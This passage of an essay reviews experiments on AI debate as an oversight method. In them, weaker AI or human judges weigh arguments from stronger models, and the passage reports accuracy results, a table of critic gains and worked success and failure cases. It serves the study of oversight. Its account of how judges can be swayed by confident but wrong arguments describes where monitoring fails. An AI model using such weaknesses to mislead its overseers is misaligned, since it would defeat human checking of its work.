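In another part of the study, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in small groups led by a neutral coordinator. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. The percentages are consistent with six people changing to the right answer and seven changing to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

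This is less surprising given that, unlike a group solving the puzzle about the shop's prices, these people had all read the same debate and had no simple calculation to show each other. Another 105 people discussed the debate with two AI systems, each assigned to argue for one of the two answers. This was in effect another short debate, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain well within the range of chance.

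### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Almost everything known about how debate works on different kinds of question comes from experiments with AI judges. These experiments can include thousands of debates on many subjects, but we can only infer that their results apply to people.

The broadest of these studies, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), used nine sets of questions, on subjects including stories, mathematics, logic, science and images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four AI systems, most of them weaker, played the judges. In three of the sets, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and differed from them only in ability.

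Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every kind of task, but the results were mixed when it was compared with judges answering unaided. When the text was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than without help, although all of them did better still when they could read the text. With nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 improved somewhat, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and the weakest judge did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself, where the debaters had no more knowledge than the judge and so could hardly help it.

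Kenton and colleagues also made the comparison Roger had called for, in which the expert picks the answer. On the questions with hidden texts, the expert picked correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate after hearing that expert alone than after hearing an opponent as well. They believed the lone expert about equally often whether the answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones, and since there were about seven right answers for every wrong one, their overall accuracy fell. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well either way, while weaker judges did worse with an opponent. This supports Roger's view, though his prediction was about an expert trained to persuade, and these experts had no training for the task.

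People might gain more from debate than these AI judges did. Kenton and colleagues suspect that AI systems get a lot of practice at answering questions but very little at weighing two sides of an argument, and they call for a comparison with human judges. The human results so far fit the same pattern. Debate didn't help judges who could search the story themselves, but it seems to have helped when the debaters knew much more than the judge.

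The researchers also showed the same scientific debates to AI systems, which allows a direct comparison with people. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, chose the right statement 85% of the time before reading a debate and 79% afterwards, a fall that just misses statistical significance. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. People started at 41% and gained 16 points. The researchers think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That is plausible, but a judge who is already right 85% of the time also has less room to improve.

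### Whether the judge checks the objection

Debaters can also have an advantage over the judge in ability rather than in access to a hidden text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see both the problem and a proposed answer. One AI system solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. A copy of that system acted as a critic and was free to agree or disagree, so the format was looser than a debate with assigned sides. A weaker AI system then judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the first system defended its chosen answer without a critic.

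Their measure, macro-F1, scores a judge separately on recognising right solutions and wrong ones, then averages the two scores. If 70 solutions out of 100 are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% without having judged anything. The same judge's macro-F1 is 41%, the average of 82% on the right solutions and 0% on the wrong ones.

The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the claims.

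| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Checked, one speaker | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

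Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tests the critic's objection instead of merely summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The researchers also acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when they gave the judge simpler instructions.

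*When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, a plainer account of the same experiments, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree of connected points. Each point has a count, which includes itself and every point below it, and the counts must add up to a requested total. With three points the smallest possible total is 5, but the program would accept a request for 3. On its own, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the request for 3, the judge worked out the minimum itself and rejected the program.

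In the failure, the critic correctly said that another program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge made a table of checks, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and confidently approved it.

Boudreau and McCubbins's students had similar trouble using the experts' reasons on hard mathematics problems.

Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made almost no difference in the successful pairings, because the critic's opening speech already contained the objection. Rebuttals may matter more to human judges, since some of the mistakes in the story debates came from stopping after one round.

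Experts may not be able to turn some kinds of knowledge into objections that others can check. Michael and colleagues point out that a few quoted lines could settle a question about a story, whereas some expertise comes from seeing thousands of cases and is hard to put into words. For example, a dealer who has handled paintings for forty years may be right that one is a forgery without being able to explain how he can tell. In a debate he would have to give the judge explicit reasons, and his opponent could refute all of them even though the painting was a forgery. Michael and colleagues also haven't tested political or ethical questions, on which judges have strong feelings and may not agree on what would count as a right answer.
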